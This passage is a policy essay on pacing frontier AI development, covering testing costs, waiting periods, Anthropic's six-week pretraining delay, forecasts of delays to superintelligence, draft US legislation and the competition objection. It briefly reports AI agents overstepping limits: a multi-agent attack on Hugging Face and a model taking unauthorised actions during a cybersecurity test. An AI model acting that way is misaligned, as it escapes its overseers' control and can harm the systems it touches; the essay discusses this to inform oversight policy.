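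Parts of this are already happening. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic has limited the internal use of one frontier model until it has tested the model further. There may also soon be more auditors to receive the fingerprints. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

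Computing costs are not the main obstacle to frequent tests. In the earlier example of a model that completes a 32-step attack 3 percent of the time, a company needed 86 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success. At $168 an attempt, the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, those attempts would cost about $14,000. Monthly tests would cost about $170,000 a year, which is very little for a frontier developer.

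The labour is harder to find. Under METR's template, a company can rule out a capability only after trying as hard to bring it out as an attacker with the model's weights might. Testers may have to fine-tune the model on harmful tasks, connect it to useful tools, try many kinds of instructions and have several copies work together. They must also read the transcripts to check whether a failure reflects a real weakness or a trivial mistake. Anthropic struggled to do this four times a year. Without far more specialists, twelve full rounds a year would force testers to take the kind of shortcuts that led Anthropic to lengthen its interval.

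A company could instead run quick automated tests at every checkpoint and full rounds of testing at only a few. Suppose a quick test has a 50 percent chance of catching a dangerous model. If its misses are independent, the chance of missing the danger at four checkpoints in a row is about 6 percent. But if the test misses because it measures the wrong skill, it will probably miss every time, and the chance stays near 50 percent.

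Some problems also take time to appear. Annawang says the behaviour of large groups of agents, very long tasks and the effects of memory are hard to examine in a short period, and suggests lengthening the wait as models improve. The attack on Hugging Face involved many agents working together, so a short test of one copy of the model could easily have missed the danger. Longer tests are better at finding such problems, but their results come later, and a company can't run them on every checkpoint without slowing its work.

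After a jump, tests of unfinished versions can give the company time to stop the run, but not time to build protections. The ban on internal use then protects the company from the model's own actions until the tests are complete.

### Slowing the growth itself

The first three changes help the company that makes them, while slower growth gives everyone more time, including hospitals, software makers and governments. Halving the growth rate more than doubles the time left for building, because testing and deciding take the same time at any speed. In the fast-growth example, the time left for building rises from 0.2 months to 7.4.

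Westover compares waiting until models are close to a threshold with driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is should brake sooner, because the brakes may work less well than expected. Similarly, protections may arrive late, and a company may hesitate to stop.

So far companies have slowed down mostly after something went wrong. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by AISI. OpenAI had stopped some training for two weeks after its own incident. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, welcomed both pauses but told Fortune that the industry needed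 "predictable, verifiable pacing", not ad hoc decisions.

No incident prompted Anthropic's next delay. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. The company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by then. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that make models more capable to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved.

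As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the law to require such a waiting period, to limit how fast AI can improve AI. He suggests 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend.

These measures would probably gain much less time than their lengths suggest. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has modelled them, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers keep making smaller-scale discoveries during the delay, so the run that begins in January can use better methods than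 one that began in November. Amodei agrees that this will make up some of the lost time, "but far from all". He and Lifland may be describing different delays, since a particular model could arrive weeks later even if AI in general reached a dangerous level almost as soon as it would have otherwise.

A wait after each new model adds more time because it repeats. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such a wait would delay superintelligence. Lifland estimated the delay to two earlier milestones.

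| Wait after each new model | AI research fully automated | Nearly all white-collar work automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | No separate estimate | No separate estimate | 126 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | No estimate |

The estimates come from the same group's modelling, so they are not independent, and Lifland stresses that his are very uncertain. He also generously assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The effect is modest because researchers go on using the best model they already have during the wait, and that model is only slightly worse. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a model 14 days behind the newest one has a time horizon about 8 percent shorter. The difference is about 32 percent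 at 60 days and 43 percent at 90 days.

In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models are good enough to teach researchers a great deal about alignment. Gould and Bostock find that a 60-day wait would provide about a third of the one-year goal. In the fast-growth example, the company is 5.8 months short, so even a two-month delay that fell entirely between the alarm and the threshold would cover only about a third of the gap. The AI Futures Project has suggested a stronger version, in which companies may use only models at least nine months old for AI research.

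It is too early to know what the slowdown will cost Anthropic. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, cites a Reuters report that the company's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. One morning's share price is weak evidence, particularly as Anthropic still sells the two models it released three weeks before the news. The cost would come later, if customers moved to a rival with a better model.

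Slower growth doesn't make each jump smaller. A pause in large training runs may even make the next jump bigger, because the next run can use all the methods researchers worked out during the pause. A waiting period is more useful for handling abrupt jumps, since it at least keeps a surprisingly strong model from speeding up research before anyone has examined it. But Anthropic's 14-day waiting period applies only to capabilities research, so staff can still use the new model for other work.

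### Limits in law

The discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, a bill in the US Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, according to Hashim and colleagues. An earlier outline of the bill, the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), describes mandatory safety frameworks, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Two rival bills would let the government block dangerous models, and one of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model is released.

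Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. In that time, horizons would grow about sixfold if they doubled every 7 months and 32-fold if they doubled every 3.6 months. At the faster rate, they would grow from 27 hours today to more than 800 hours before those measures started.

Regulators would also need a reliable way to measure growth. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 covered a range of three and a half doublings, so a regulator using it could not have told whether the next model was twice as capable or about the same. A limit on growth could require a developer to hold back a model that had improved too much, but it could not reliably prevent the jump, because developers learn exactly how capable a model is only after training it. A waiting period is easier to enforce because an auditor only has to count days. For similar reasons, a cap on the computing power companies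 use for AI research, which the AI Futures Project prefers, may be more practical than a limit on capability.

### The objection from competition

A company that slows down alone may fall behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would do better by cooperating but each has a reason to defect. In an essay quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week pause could use up nearly half of a three-month lead. Amodei also says the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, and he rejects a complete pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

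One reply is that companies should slow down together. In the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop a way to do this. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Amodei thinks some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. A law that applied to every American developer would remove most of the domestic disadvantage of slowing down, but Chinese developers could still catch up.

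Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, answer that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill and less advanced algorithms and models to steal. This is plausible, but nobody knows how large the effect would be, because leading American companies have never stopped for long enough to find out. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei adds that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and can restrain China in other ways. Amodei supports three bills to restrain China, including one on chip security.

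Others think a company should slow down whatever its rivals do. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) objects that Amodei recommends waits of 60 to 90 days for everyone but has adopted only 14 days for Anthropic. Even if six more generations of models remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, which he considers optimistic, he calculates that the 14-day waits would add 84 days in all. He believes that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, without conditions, and he supports stopping unilaterally to raise awareness of the danger. His argument is persuasive to someone who shares his view of the risk, but not to a company that doubts that view or expects a less careful rival to take its place.

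The American lead roughly limits how much time the United States could gain on its own. A lead of 6 to 12 months would cover the two to five months of delay that Lifland estimates for a 60- to 90-day wait, but not three years for the strongest security. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and therefore an agreement with China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing the lead.
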